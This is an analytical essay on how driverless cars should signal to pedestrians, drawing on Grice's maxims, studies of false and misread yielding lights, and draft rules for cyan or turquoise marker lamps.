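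Advice conveys an intention too. People will take "Walk" to mean that the car will wait, as they would a driver's wave. They may also take it to mean that the rest of the road is safe, since they can assume that a cooperative adviser would check before recommending that they cross.

Some messages combine two kinds. Nissan's 2015 concept car displayed "Stopping" on its windscreen and then "After you". The second phrase invites the pedestrian to go, but it commits the car only to going second, which the car's software can control.

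### How persuasive "Walk" is

Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran two large online surveys. In the first, 1,466 people in 72 countries rated how clear they found 28 images, videos and patent drawings of 22 concepts from the car industry. Eleven of the concepts addressed the pedestrian's actions, six described the car's, four did both, and one was impossible to classify. Most of the industry's early ideas therefore included some advice.

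The four clearest items all contained text that at least partly addressed the pedestrian, although advice was not consistently clearer than information about the car. The clearest was a video in which a Daimler concept displayed "go ahead" and a pair of eyes. The least clear was a projection showing that a door was about to open, perhaps because cars do not normally signal this. Some people misunderstood what the devices were for, and up to 8% described a given item as a sensor or as scanning something. The items also varied in format and setting, so this survey cannot isolate the effect of the message.

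The second survey could. Another 1,319 people, from 75 countries, saw the same photograph of an approaching car with different displays on its front, and answered whether they would feel safe crossing. These are the results for green displays. (The paper gives some of the figures directly, and the rest follow because each row adds up to 100%.)

| Display | Would feel safe | Not sure | Would not feel safe |
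|---|---|---|---|
| "WALK" | 85.6% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| "WILL STOP" | 69.5% | 9.8% | 20.7% |
| No text | 24.7% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| "WON'T STOP" | 19.1% | 7.4% | 73.5% |
| "DON'T WALK" | 20.4% | 6.0% | 73.6% |

"WALK" beat "WILL STOP" by 16 percentage points in green and by about 14 in white. Most of the difference in green came from people who would not feel safe rather than people who were unsure. They presumably understood "WILL STOP" but did not think it was enough. That is reasonable, because the car might stop too late, for something else, or only briefly. "WALK" avoids these doubts because pedestrians don't have to work out for themselves whether to cross.

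Advice has no such advantage when the message is to stay put. Almost exactly the same share of people refused to cross for "DON'T WALK" as for "WON'T STOP", and the other two colours gave similar results. A designer can therefore warn pedestrians just as effectively by describing what the car will do. Advice is more persuasive only when it tells people to cross, which is also when a mistake could put somebody in front of a car.

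Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that advice is easier to act on because people start from their own point of view, and adjusting to somebody else's takes time and effort. They cite psychological research which found that people stick to their own viewpoint more under time pressure. A pedestrian reading "WILL STOP" has to turn a statement about the car into a decision about what to do, and on a real road would have only a few seconds. The advantage of "Walk" might therefore be larger in traffic than in a survey.

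But the survey measured stated feelings about a still image. Respondents could not see whether the car was slowing, which is the evidence pedestrians normally rely on, and there was a driver in the seat. A fifth said they would feel safe in front of a car displaying "DON'T WALK", which suggests some were careless or inclined to answer yes to everything. The differences between messages are more trustworthy than the percentages. The survey also cannot show whether the people reassured by "WALK" would have been right to cross.

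### Why reviewers reject advice

Despite results like these, researchers mostly recommend against giving pedestrians advice. Tran and colleagues compared 55 reviews and taxonomies of external interfaces and found broad agreement that messages should be "informative rather than advisory", though they acknowledge that pedestrians in experiments sometimes prefer direct instructions. Companies have made the same recommendation. Volvo warned in 2018 that instructing other people could confuse them, and Cefkin argued that an interface should communicate the car's own state.

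The most serious objection to giving advice is that a car's designers cannot guarantee what other traffic will do. Bazilinskyy and colleagues give the example of an undetected vehicle coming from the opposite direction. Suppose that the software is right 99% of the time when it signals a stop, and that in one crossing out of 20 another vehicle comes through the far lane without stopping. "Stopping" would then be false in one encounter out of 100, while "Walk" would be bad advice in about six (1 − 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.06). Better sensors would make "Walk" wrong less often, but a car sometimes cannot detect traffic any further down the far lane than the pedestrian can see, and it may hide the pedestrian from an approaching driver.

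A pedestrian who reads "Stopping" still has a reason to check the far lane. "Walk" seems to imply that the far lane is clear, so it may also discourage the pedestrian from checking and discovering that it isn't.

The designers do not know who will read the message either. On a road with two 4.2 m lanes, a person walking at 1.4 m/s crosses in six seconds, while someone walking at 0.8 m/s needs ten and a half. If an oncoming car will arrive in eight seconds, the slower person would be in the middle of the far lane when it did. "Walk" would be good advice for the faster person but dangerous for the slower one. If both are waiting at the kerb, they will both see the message, and neither can tell whether it was for them. "Stopping" has less of this problem because it is equally true for everyone who reads it, although people may still disagree about how they should respond.

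Liability is less clear. Bazilinskyy and colleagues point out that an instruction to walk could have legal consequences if it led somebody into danger. A company could hardly blame a pedestrian for following its sign. But a false "Stopping" would also invite a lawsuit. According to Tran and colleagues, research has largely ignored liability, and manufacturers might even welcome external signals to show that their cars had behaved transparently. The legal argument for information over advice therefore depends on the practical point that a company takes responsibility for less when it describes only its own car.

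Pedestrian crossing lights do give advice by showing a green figure, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues mention this in favour of advice. The authority that runs the lights has grounds for its advice because it normally controls the lights facing drivers as well, whereas a single car controls only itself. Advice from a car would be easier to justify if the car could find out what every nearby vehicle was going to do, but most of those vehicles will have human drivers for years.

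The two guidance documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a 2018 technical report (ISO/TR 23049) and a 2025 specification (ISO/PAS 23735), also recommend against giving advice. This puts the maxim of quality ahead of the ease of understanding that "Walk" offers, which is consistent with Grice's ranking of the maxims. It is the right priority for cars because of the risk to a pedestrian who follows bad advice.

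### Adding status or detection to intention

With advice ruled out, a car could display the other kinds of message and stay within ISO's limit of three, but it is not clear that it should. In the Braunschweig test-track experiment, the pulse that meant "yielding" helped people start crossing sooner, but the steady status light did not.

Evidence on detection is less consistent. The reviews that Tran and colleagues compared report that designers and participants often give intention priority over detection, but not in every study. Results on advice also vary. Some studies find that people prefer it to information about the vehicle, while others find no effect. More work would not necessarily settle this, since what to communicate is already the most studied aspect of interface design, covered in 89 of the 620 publications. Tran and colleagues decided against combining results statistically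 because studies used the same name for different measures and ran in settings as different as virtual reality and public roads.

The maxims give some guidance where the experiments do not. Once a car has signalled that it will stop for a particular person, that person can infer that it has detected them. A separate detection signal would repeat this, which goes against the second half of the maxim of quantity, that one should say no more than is needed. A detection signal adds information only before the car has decided what to do, or when it has decided not to stop. Before the car has decided, people may take the signal for a promise to yield. When it has decided not to stop, the signal is mildly useful because a pedestrian learns that the car is driving on deliberately, but a plain warning would be clearer.

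The case for signalling detection is stronger where several people are waiting, because an intention signal alone does not show whom the car is stopping for. However, a detection light solves this problem only if each person can tell where it is pointing.

### Whether people notice, and whether cars should carry a label

Status may be the least useful message for deciding when to cross, but people seldom work it out for themselves. Harkin and colleagues (2025) found this with pedestrians and cyclists, and Berge and colleagues (2025) found it with cyclists.

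Almost every cyclist whom Berge and colleagues prompted could see that there was no driver, so the problem was attention, not visibility. People do not usually look for information they have no use for, and the pedestrians Moore and colleagues observed hardly changed how they walked around a car with nobody at the wheel, so opponents of labels can conclude that status matters little on the street. Supporters can reply that people fail to look because every car they have met had a driver, and that this habit is poor evidence of what they will need once some cars have none. The experiments do not settle this, but they suggest that a small lamp would have little effect until people had learned to look for it.

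The best arguments for a label concern people other than pedestrians. Dow (2026), in *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for robotaxis, following Mercedes/China*, mentions police officers, who need to know that nobody is in the driver's seat, and rescuers, who might otherwise search for a missing driver after a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a United Nations working paper that gives similar reasons: social acceptance, traffic management and enforcement, and getting emergency vehicles through. An officer who sees a man reading behind the wheel needs to know the car's status to decide whether to pull him over.

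One argument against labelling automated cars is that people may exploit them. Another is that even an accurate label can mislead, because it covers different systems. A pedestrian who has learned that one company's robotaxis stop early and readily may expect the same of any car with a turquoise lamp, including one whose software is much less cautious. A label will also become less informative as automated cars become more common, and would no longer help pedestrians tell cars apart if every car drove itself.

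These objections are good reasons not to rely on a status lamp at crossings, but they don't justify rejecting it altogether. Police and rescuers have a definite use for it, and it at least keeps pedestrians from being misled by the face of the person behind the wheel.

### The rules for marker lamps

Regulators have mostly accepted the argument for labelling driverless cars, but disagree about whether to require the labels. On 23 October 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed changing the federal lighting standard to allow cyan marker lamps. PRIA's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* lists the notice as Federal Register document 2026-21794, on modernising the standard for vehicles with automated driving systems.

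Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* gives the details. A car could have one or two lamps on each of its four sides. They would have to shine steadily, switch on and off together, and sit at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground, visibly separate from other lights. Manufacturers could not add further cyan lights along the body. The lamps would be optional for driverless cars.

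The lamps may come on only when nobody has to watch the road, which is a narrower condition than software driving the car. Dow contrasts Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which lets the driver hand over responsibility in certain conditions, with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which leaves the driver responsible throughout. Under the draft, the first could show cyan and the second could not, even if software was steering both. A lit lamp would therefore mean that nobody has to watch the road, but pedestrians could not conclude from an unlit one that a human is steering or, because the lamps are optional, even that a human has to watch the road.

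EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren't Expected to Monitor* (2026) reports that NHTSA thinks a shared signal may help other road users recognise the car's mode. According to the article, the agency has not quantified any safety benefit and lacks the information to justify requiring the lamps. Comments were due by 25 November 2026, and the lamps remain a proposal until the agency issues a final rule.

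The draft takes its specifications from SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), a voluntary recommended practice that the engineering body first issued in 2019 and revised in December 2025. It covers how manufacturers should install the lamps and when the lamps should switch on.

GTB is an international group of lighting experts that prepares technical proposals for UN vehicle rules. In June 2026, its *ADS marker lamps* (2026) proposed mandatory turquoise lamps at the front and rear of motor vehicles, with side lamps also mandatory on some vehicles, depending on their length. The lamps would light automatically, only in fully automated mode. Nobody would be able to switch them by hand, which protects the maxim of quality by stopping a driver from falsely signalling that the car is driving itself. By September, however, GTB had a working draft whose installation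 rules apply only if a vehicle has the lamps. The draft also includes a tentative statement that nothing prevents a ban on using them.

The September paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs recommends lamps at the front and rear, with optional side lamps, and rules out flashing. It would let manufacturers combine a marker lamp with a direction indicator if the marker goes off on the side that is indicating. The turn signal would then take priority over the status signal, in line with the maxim of relation. But NHTSA's draft requires all the marker lamps to switch on and off together, so a car built this way would apparently break the American rule.

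| Jurisdiction or body | Document | Must a car have the lamp? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Draft change to the federal lighting standard, October 2026 | No |
| SAE International | Recommended practice, revised December 2025 | No |
| United Nations | Draft specifications, June 2026 | Yes, front and rear |
| United Nations | Working draft, September 2026 | No |
| China | Draft national standard, 2023 | Not in force when Tran and colleagues reviewed it |
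| Singapore | Rules for automated vehicle trials, 2024 | Authorities can require distinctive lighting |

Tran and colleagues found only one country, Singapore, with an enacted law specifically for automated vehicles that covered external signals. Elsewhere, most restrictions come from older lighting rules. American and Canadian standards limit the colours, positions, brightness and flashing patterns of exterior lamps, and a UN regulation allows headlamps to project only white symbols onto the road. Lawmakers wrote these rules for cars with drivers, to stop new lights from interfering with old ones. The rules now also make it hard for companies to test new intention signals.

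### What cars signal now

Cars already on the road send a wider range of messages than the draft rules include, but most are not about yielding. According to Tran and colleagues, Waymo's roof dome uses yellow and green symbols to warn that a pedestrian is crossing or that somebody is getting in or out, and also alerts cyclists when a door is about to open. Waymo added external sound to communicate with emergency responders and a melody to help riders with poor sight find the car. In 2025 it added legally required reversing beeps.

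The warning about a crossing pedestrian fits none of the four kinds. It tells others what the car has detected, which is highly relevant to people who cannot see the pedestrian, such as a driver coming up behind, but less useful to anyone else. It also partly answers the objection to "Walk", because the car gives other drivers a reason to stop without claiming that they will. The door message is an ordinary intention signal. People in the survey by Bazilinskyy and colleagues understood a projected door warning poorly, so Waymo cannot assume that every cyclist will understand its message the first time.

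Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Mercedes-Benz tested its turquoise lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025, according to Potter. In China, Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on motion cues, while WeRide uses a conventional horn, in keeping with local driving habits. Navya and Drive.ai went much further and tried out text, symbols and emoji. Drive.ai's designs included the messages "Waiting for You to Cross", which mostly describes the car, and "Safe to Cross", which is a claim about the whole road.

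So the signals that companies have put into service include almost no advice to pedestrians and, apart from ordinary indicators, little about intention. This may be because motion cues are enough for most encounters, as the observations in Leeds, Athens and Munich suggested, or because companies avoid making promises to pedestrians. Operators have not published evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations.

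### Whether the rules let a car say enough

Tran and colleagues describe the path from research to regulation as a funnel. The 620 publications and 29 concept cars they found cover projections, faces, text and sound. The ten passenger-car deployments use fewer and plainer kinds of signal, and the rules specify fewer still, mostly lighting and colour. They interpret this narrowing as convergence, with practicality and safety ruling out what would not work on a street.

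The comparison is useful, but the messages that reach deployment are not necessarily the most informative. The counts come from separate searches, so the ten deployments were not selected from the 29 concepts. A company can also drop an idea because it costs too much or because its lawyers dislike it. Tran and colleagues describe the core of the field as simple visual cues that clarify what the car intends to do, but the rules discussed below mostly specify a lamp that shows the car's status.

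This is sensible because a regulator can define status precisely, test it in a workshop, and be confident that a steady lamp is accurate. To approve an intention signal, it would have to judge how often a car does what its software planned. NHTSA does not think it has enough information to require even the status lamp. Grice's maxims of quantity and quality clash here, and the regulators have favoured quality.

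A status lamp does not satisfy the maxim of quantity for a pedestrian at a kerb. In the first few seconds of braking, they need to know whether the car will stop, and the lamp does not tell them. It gives an officer at the roadside about the right amount of information, because his purpose is different. Permitting status lamps is therefore defensible, but it would be a mistake to treat them as the answer to the pedestrian's problem and to let old lighting rules block a better one.

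Tran and colleagues suggest that regulators allow for later additions by fixing a small set of signals that every vehicle shares and permitting extra ones for particular places or users. They compare this with indicators and brake lights, which began as optional additions to hand signals before lawmakers standardised them. To satisfy the maxim of quantity, the shared set should include a signal for yielding once there is evidence that cars can give it reliably.

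The signal that a car is going to yield should probably come from a separate lamp, although the simplest upgrade would be to make the turquoise marker pulse. The van's light did this in Braunschweig, and people who had learned about the pulse seem to have read the steady light as a sign that the van would not stop for them. If regulators adopted the same scheme, every older car with a steady marker would start to give that impression, even while braking for somebody at the kerb.

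## Saying only what will turn out true

A separate yielding lamp would give pedestrians the information they most need, but unlike a status lamp, it would signal what the car will do in the next few seconds. "Stopping" is accurate only if the car then stops, which nobody can check when the lamp comes on. A company can rule out deliberate bluffing by policy, so the harder part of following Grice's maxim of quality is having adequate evidence that the car will stop.

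### Three ways to mislead a pedestrian

A signal can be false from the start, because a fault lights the lamp or because the software has planned a stop that the tyres don't have the grip to make. It can also become false later, when the plan changes. Suppose a car brakes for a woman at the kerb, but its software then classifies her as waiting for a bus, and the car speeds up just as she steps out.

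A true signal can also mislead when people read too much into it. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that stops and signals that it is safe to cross while the car in the next lane keeps going. A pedestrian may also read "Stopping" as "stopping for you" when the car is slowing for somebody else.

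Better sensors and self-checks can reduce signals that are false from the start, and a rule about when the software may change a plan can reduce how often the car abandons one it has signalled. Neither helps when people read too much into a true signal. In Grice's terms, that is a false implicature, and the car has still followed the maxim as worded because the lamp showed nothing untrue. But in the petrol example, B is answerable for letting A think the garage is open, because B knows what A will infer and does nothing to prevent it. Designers who know how pedestrians read a lamp are likewise answerable if they do nothing to prevent a false inference.

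### What counts as adequate evidence

A person who says "I'll stop" usually knows this because he has decided to, not because he has studied his own habits. Similarly, the software that lights a driverless car's signal lamp also controls the brakes, so it has direct access to the car's plan. But driving software typically recalculates that plan several times a second, and any new plan can leave out the stop. The current plan is therefore excellent evidence of what the car will do in the next tenth of a second, but weaker evidence for the next four seconds.

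Designers could require that the lamp come on only when the car's plan is fixed, braking has begun, and the car can stop in time on the current road surface.

Fixing the plan means that later recalculations may change how the car stops but not whether it stops, except in an emergency. This improves the evidence because the car, unlike a weather forecaster, can make its own forecast come true.

Requiring the car to start braking before it signals protects against faults that keep it from braking as planned. The software should check that the car is slowing, not just that it has sent a command to the brakes.

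A car with a fixed plan and working brakes can still fail to stop in time if the road is slippery. The car in the earlier example needs to brake at 2.4 m/s² to stop from 50 km/h in 40 m. Dry asphalt allows roughly 7 m/s², but packed snow may allow only about 2 m/s². On snow the car would need 48 m, and it would pass its intended stopping point at about 21 km/h. A simple safeguard would be to light the lamp only when the stop needs less than half the braking the surface can provide. The example car would just meet this condition on wet asphalt that allows 5 m/s².

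Each of these conditions can delay the lamp, and how much delay is acceptable depends on how much harm a false signal does.

### Report, prediction or promise

"I am yielding" could be a report of what the car is doing, a prediction of what it will do, or a promise to do it. If the car then does not stop, the report may still have been true when it was made, but the prediction was false and the promise was broken.

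If the signal is a report, it was true when the car gave it, and the car only has to switch it off when the facts change. If it is a prediction, it can turn out wrong without anybody being at fault, as a good weather forecast can. The company is then responsible for how often its cars' predictions are right, and one failure in 10,000 might be an excellent record. A promise is stricter because it entitles the pedestrian to rely on the car. Driving on because a gap has opened in the next lane then wrongs that pedestrian, even if nobody is hurt and the car's record is otherwise perfect.

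Pedestrians have to treat the signal as a promise, because they act on it by stepping into the road, where they would be injured if it turned out to be false. They cannot cross and still protect themselves against a small chance that it is wrong. A company cannot avoid this problem by wording the signal as a report of what the car is doing, because people may read even "I am braking" as a sign that the car will yield, as they did in *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*.

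Companies should therefore write their software as if lighting the lamp were a promise by the company to stop the car. Once the lamp is lit, the car should not abandon the stop to save time. Keeping the promise could be dangerous, for instance if a lorry behind the car fails to slow down, so the software should allow an exception for emergencies and check behind the car before lighting the lamp. But once the lamp is lit, the software also has to assume that the pedestrian may already have stepped out.

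If a car's statement turns out to be false, the right response also depends on whether the statement was a report or a promise. The car can correct a report just by changing its display. If it has made a promise and then starts to slide, it should keep braking as hard as it can, sound its horn, and steer away from the pedestrian if there is room.

### What people do when the light is wrong

Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, tested false signals with online videos. In each video, a small car or a bus approached at 30 km/h through a space shared by pedestrians and vehicles. Its light band was off, steadily lit to show that it was driving itself, or pulsing to show that it would yield. The vehicle braked almost to a halt in half the clips and kept its speed in the rest, so the pulsing light was sometimes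 false. Every clip ended with the vehicle 11 m away. The 149 participants, who had learned what the lights meant, then rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7.

| | Light off | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car yields | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Car keeps its speed | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Bus yields | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |
| Bus keeps its speed | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |

Compared with no light, the pulsing light raised people's willingness to cross in front of the car by 1.8 points when the signal was true and the car slowed, and by 1.7 points when it was false and the car kept its speed. For the bus, both increases were 1.9 points. People clearly noticed the motion, since their ratings were much lower when the vehicle kept its speed, but they did not discount the light when they saw that the vehicle had not slowed. With a false signal, they were almost as willing to cross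 in front of a car 1.3 seconds away at full speed as in front of an unlit car that had slowed to 2 km/h.

These are ratings, and the average response to a false signal was still on the unwilling side of the scale. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that using a home computer may make speed harder to judge and the light more prominent. They contrast their result with a 2020 experiment by Dey and others, in which people watching a real vehicle relied mainly on its motion when that conflicted with the light.

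A later virtual-reality experiment by Lau, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024), *Matching vs. Mismatching Signals of External Human-Machine Interface and Vehicle Kinematics*, gave a more reassuring result. It again combined small and large vehicles with the three states of the light, and they concluded that participants tended to rely on the vehicle's motion when the signals conflicted. But Lee and Domeyer report that 3 of the 31 participants crossed unsafely in front of a vehicle that was not yielding when its light was pulsing, and that nobody did so when the light was steady or off. The two statements are compatible, since the other 28 participants did not cross unsafely. With so few participants, the true rate of unsafe crossing with the pulsing light could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. *Safe interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2025), by the German Aerospace Center (DLR),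 appears to describe the same study and adds that participants pressed a button on a hand controller to show when they would cross, so people might be more or less careful when they have to walk.

In the most worrying experiment, participants did walk. For *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues put 60 people in a room-sized simulator in Leeds, where they could see their own bodies and step into a projected road. A car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h. Participants knew that a pulsing white band of light meant the car was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not yield. In the first 36 trials the light came on 18 times, and the car yielded each time. In the 37th trial the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car did not slow down.

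When the car reached them, 19 of the 53 people in the analysis (36%) were on the road. In all the earlier trials in which the car kept going without a light, only four people had been on the road when it arrived. The researchers had excluded seven participants who repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding, so the 36% does not come from people who ignored the traffic altogether. The 19 started walking as soon as the light came on. Others also stepped out but noticed in time and began moving back about a second before the car arrived.

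An earlier experiment seems to contradict this, but only four or five people in it saw the dangerous kind of error. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people each meet a car 12 times in virtual reality. The car's display showed a green figure when it would stop and a yellow hand when it would not. For nine people, the display was wrong on the ninth trial, and all nine waited. The error alternated between a green figure on a car that kept going, which is the dangerous kind, and a yellow hand on a car that stopped. If each person who saw the dangerous error had a 36% chance of being misled, as in Leeds, there would still be an 11% to 17% chance that none of them would be. The experiment is better evidence about the harmless error, since people obeyed the yellow hand even when the car had stopped in front of them.

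Holländer and colleagues also asked participants to rate their safety, their trust in the display and their confidence in the car. All three ratings fell sharply on the ninth trial and recovered on the tenth. This drop is the relevant evidence of the harm. The paper cites a significant difference between the two groups, but its table shows that the group with the faulty display gave higher average ratings over the whole session. Afterwards, 12 of the 18 participants said they had noticed nothing special about the car, and only two said it had not behaved as expected.

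### Repeated errors and older pedestrians

Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, studied the effect of repeated signal failures. They showed 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 people aged 65 to 77 videos of a car approaching through a car park at 15 km/h. A steady light meant that the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant that it would let the viewer cross an empty parking space. The signals were correct in the first 18 trials and wrong in six of the next 18. Sometimes the sweeping light came on but the car drove straight past, and sometimes the light stayed steady while the car turned into the space.

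Average trust started at 4.75 out of 7, rose to 5.32 after the correct signals, and fell to 4.04 after the errors. That last score is still about the middle of the scale, which is generous for a signal that had just been wrong a third of the time. The older group trusted the light more overall (5.17 against 4.29) and felt safer, and their ratings of its usefulness fell less after the errors. Their trust did not fall significantly less than younger people's, so the study does not show that older people fail to learn from the signal's mistakes. It does suggest that they start with more trust, which is a concern because they are more likely to be severely injured if a car hits them.

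This experiment measured opinions, so it cannot show whether older people would actually step out more often. The Leeds study cannot show this either, because its participants were all between 18 and 35. Lee, Madigan and Wang (2026), in *Crossing in the dark*, point out that much of the research has used younger pedestrians in daylight. An older person at night may find the car's motion harder to judge, and so be less able to tell when its light signal is false.

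### Why a more reliable signal can be more dangerous

People in Leeds had good reason to trust the light, since it had been right all 18 times. Checking the car's motion takes time and attention, and it seems less worthwhile after each correct signal. People can therefore come to overtrust the light without being careless, and fewer of them are checking when the light fails.

Making a signal more reliable can fail to make pedestrians safer if more of them then act on it without checking. Suppose, using invented figures, that a signal is wrong once in 100 times and that 5% of people act on it without checking. Someone will then step in front of a moving car five times in 10,000. If engineers reduce the errors to one in 500, but 36% of people now act without checking, the figure rises to about seven in 10,000.

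This effect is limited because, at worst, everybody stops checking. In this example, a signal that is wrong less than once in 2,000 times is safer than the original even if nobody checks. Each failure becomes more dangerous as signals improve, but the total danger rises only if checking declines faster than the errors do. None of the experiments described here compared signals with different error rates, so we don't know how quickly people stop checking.

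Telling pedestrians to always check the car's motion only partly solves the problem. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching the public that a signal may be meant for somebody else, and Holländer and colleagues also recommend training. But a signal saves pedestrians the most time before they can see the car slowing, when they cannot yet tell a true signal from a false one. Pedestrians who wait to confirm every signal therefore lose much of the benefit.

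A more optimistic reply is that people learn from errors. In Leeds, the light failed again after another 12 normal trials, and this time only 5 of the 53 people were on the road, far fewer than at the first failure. Ratings also recovered quickly, although among people used to an early light, trust stayed lower than before the first failure.

Quick recovery of trust can be reasonable, since one error after a long run of correct signals is weak evidence that the next will be wrong. But it can also leave people as trusting as they were before the error. Holländer and colleagues cite research by Itoh and others finding that people who experience more isolated malfunctions seem to become less sensitive to them. A pedestrian who acts on a false signal may also not survive to learn from it, and what one pedestrian learns does not protect the next person at the kerb, who has seen only correct signals.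 The company is better placed to learn, because it can change the software in every car after a single failure.

### Tying the signal to the brakes

Another reply is to make the dangerous kind of failure mechanically difficult. If the lamp can light only while the brakes are slowing the car, it cannot signal a stop at a steady 48 km/h, as it did in Leeds. The lamp would still be useful, because gentle braking is hard to see at first.

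The Leeds study seems at first to count against this idea. Half the participants were used to a light that came on one second before the car began to brake, and the others to one that came on one second after. The researchers expected people used to the late light to be harder to mislead, because they had always been able to see the car slowing before the light came on. In the first failure, 9 of the 25 people used to the late light were on the road, against 10 of the 28 used to the early one. In the second, 5 of the 25 were on the road, against none of the 28.

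Kaleefathullah and colleagues speculate that after one failure, people used to the early light learned to wait and see whether the car braked, while the late light gave people less time to develop this habit. In any case, the result shows only that signalling late does not train people to check. In both failures the light came on without any braking, which wiring the lamp to the brakes would prevent.

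A more serious problem is that the car may be braking for something else. In the experiment on ambiguous stopping, *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for*, the signal always came on when the car began to brake. In 24 of every 30 trials the car was yielding to the participant, and in the other six it was slowing for a red light 34 m further on. Nobody told the 29 people in the analysis what the signals meant. This table shows how often they crossed in the uncertain middle part of the approach, when the car was between 6 and 39 m away.

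| | No signal | New pulsing light band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car yielding to the participant | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Car slowing for the red light | 11% | 7% | 17% |

The headlights led to more collisions than the light band, although the car was braking every time they flashed. Participants became more cautious over time, but wiring the headlights to the brakes could not prevent the mistake, because braking does not show whom the car is stopping for. The lamp should therefore light only when the brakes are slowing the car and the software has fixed a plan to yield to somebody who is waiting.

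### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Signal false from the start | Change of plan | True signal that people over-read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only while braking | Prevents most cases | Switches off if braking stops | Does not help | A later signal |
| Show uncertainty | Helps if the software knows that it is unsure | Helps if the software foresees the change | Does not help | Harder to read |
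| Withdraw the signal visibly | Helps people still at the kerb | Helps people still at the kerb | Does not help | May stop someone in the lane |
| Rely on motion alone | Removes the false signal | People must notice the car speeding up | People can still misread slowing | Slower crossings |

A pedestrian can only go or wait, so a display gains little by showing uncertainty, even though that seems the most honest option. It might read "Probably stopping" or pulse more slowly when the software is less confident. By the maxim of quantity, "probably" implies that the car can't justify a plain "Stopping", so the sensible response is to wait. An unlit lamp already produces that response, without requiring the pedestrian to interpret a degree of doubt in two seconds.

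Withdrawing a signal helps only people who have not yet relied on it. Suppose somebody steps out when the lamp lights and walks at 1.4 m/s across a 4.2 m lane. The car withdraws the signal after one second, and the person takes another second to notice and react. By then they have walked 2.8 m, so finishing the crossing is quicker than going back, but the withdrawal may make them hesitate in front of the car. If they are looking towards the far lane, they may not notice it. A lamp going dark is therefore a poor warning. A horn attracts attention better, and hard braking matters more than either. None of the experiments described here included a withdrawn signal, so designers have little evidence about how people would react.

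If a car signals only through its motion, pedestrians cannot be misled by a lamp. In Leeds, people almost never walked in front of a car that kept going without a light. But when an unlit car did yield, they entered the road later and felt less safe than when the light was on. Motion is therefore a good fallback on snow, or whenever the software cannot settle on a plan. The car has to fall back on motion before it lights the lamp, because once somebody is relying on the signal, the car must do what it signalled even if the lamp is switched off.

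## Reaching the right person, in a clear form, at the right moment

A car that signals it will stop, and then does, can still mislead someone it was not stopping for. Under Grice's maxims of relation and manner, a signal should be relevant and clear, but on a street this depends on who is looking, from where and when. The word "Stopping" is useful to the woman the car will stop for, but may endanger a man it will pass on the way. It is easy to read from 10 m and may be illegible from 50 m.

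### Two people on one kerb

Suppose a second pedestrian joins the one in the kerb example. The car approaches at 50 km/h, starts braking 40 m from its stopping point and lights a lamp that means "yielding". It is stopping for Anna, who is waiting just beyond the stopping point. Ben is on the same kerb, 10 m before the stopping point, and the software has classified him as not wanting to cross. The signal is accurate, and Anna learns what she needs to know.

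But Ben does want to cross, and he can see the lamp too. People on the test track in Braunschweig set off about two seconds after the light began pulsing. If Ben does the same, he steps out when the car is 7 m away and travelling at 33 km/h. If the car kept braking as planned, it would reach him 0.9 s later at 25 km/h, after he had walked just over a metre. To stop before reaching him, it would have to brake immediately at 5.8 m/s², which is possible on dry asphalt but may not be on wet.

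Ben's mistake is reasonable, because the lamp doesn't show whom it is for. A human driver could have looked at Anna while waving.

*Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2023) reviews 54 papers that discuss how external interfaces work with several cars or pedestrians. Thirty of the papers raised the problem of whom a signal is for, compared with 15 for information overload and 14 for safety on multi-lane roads. These counts measure researchers' concerns, and only 16 of the papers tested an interface with several cars or pedestrians. The tests give some support to the concern about whom a signal is for. In two of them, participants were more willing to cross when a car gave a signal aimed at nobody in particular than when it gave none, and in one this happened even when the car was yielding to somebody else. Conversely,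 in another study, set in a shared space where cars and pedestrians use the same surface, most participants noticed a car's light signal but did not assume it was for them, although there was no other pedestrian in the scene.

Ben may also step out because Anna does. Lee and Domeyer describe a virtual-reality study by Hübner and colleagues (2025) in which participants crossed earlier and more confidently in a group.

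One remedy is to aim the signal. *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026) uses a strip of cyan light along the bottom of the windscreen, with a brighter segment that moves sideways to match the pedestrian's position. This could distinguish people on opposite kerbs, but it would not help Ben much. If he and Anna both stand 3 m to the side of the car's path, they are less than two degrees apart as seen from the car when it begins to brake, so the bright segment would be in almost the same place for both. The experiment had only one pedestrian, so it could not test this.

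A signal that shows where the car will stop avoids the problem, because it is true for everybody. If a line appeared on the road just in front of Anna, Ben could see that the car would pass him before stopping.

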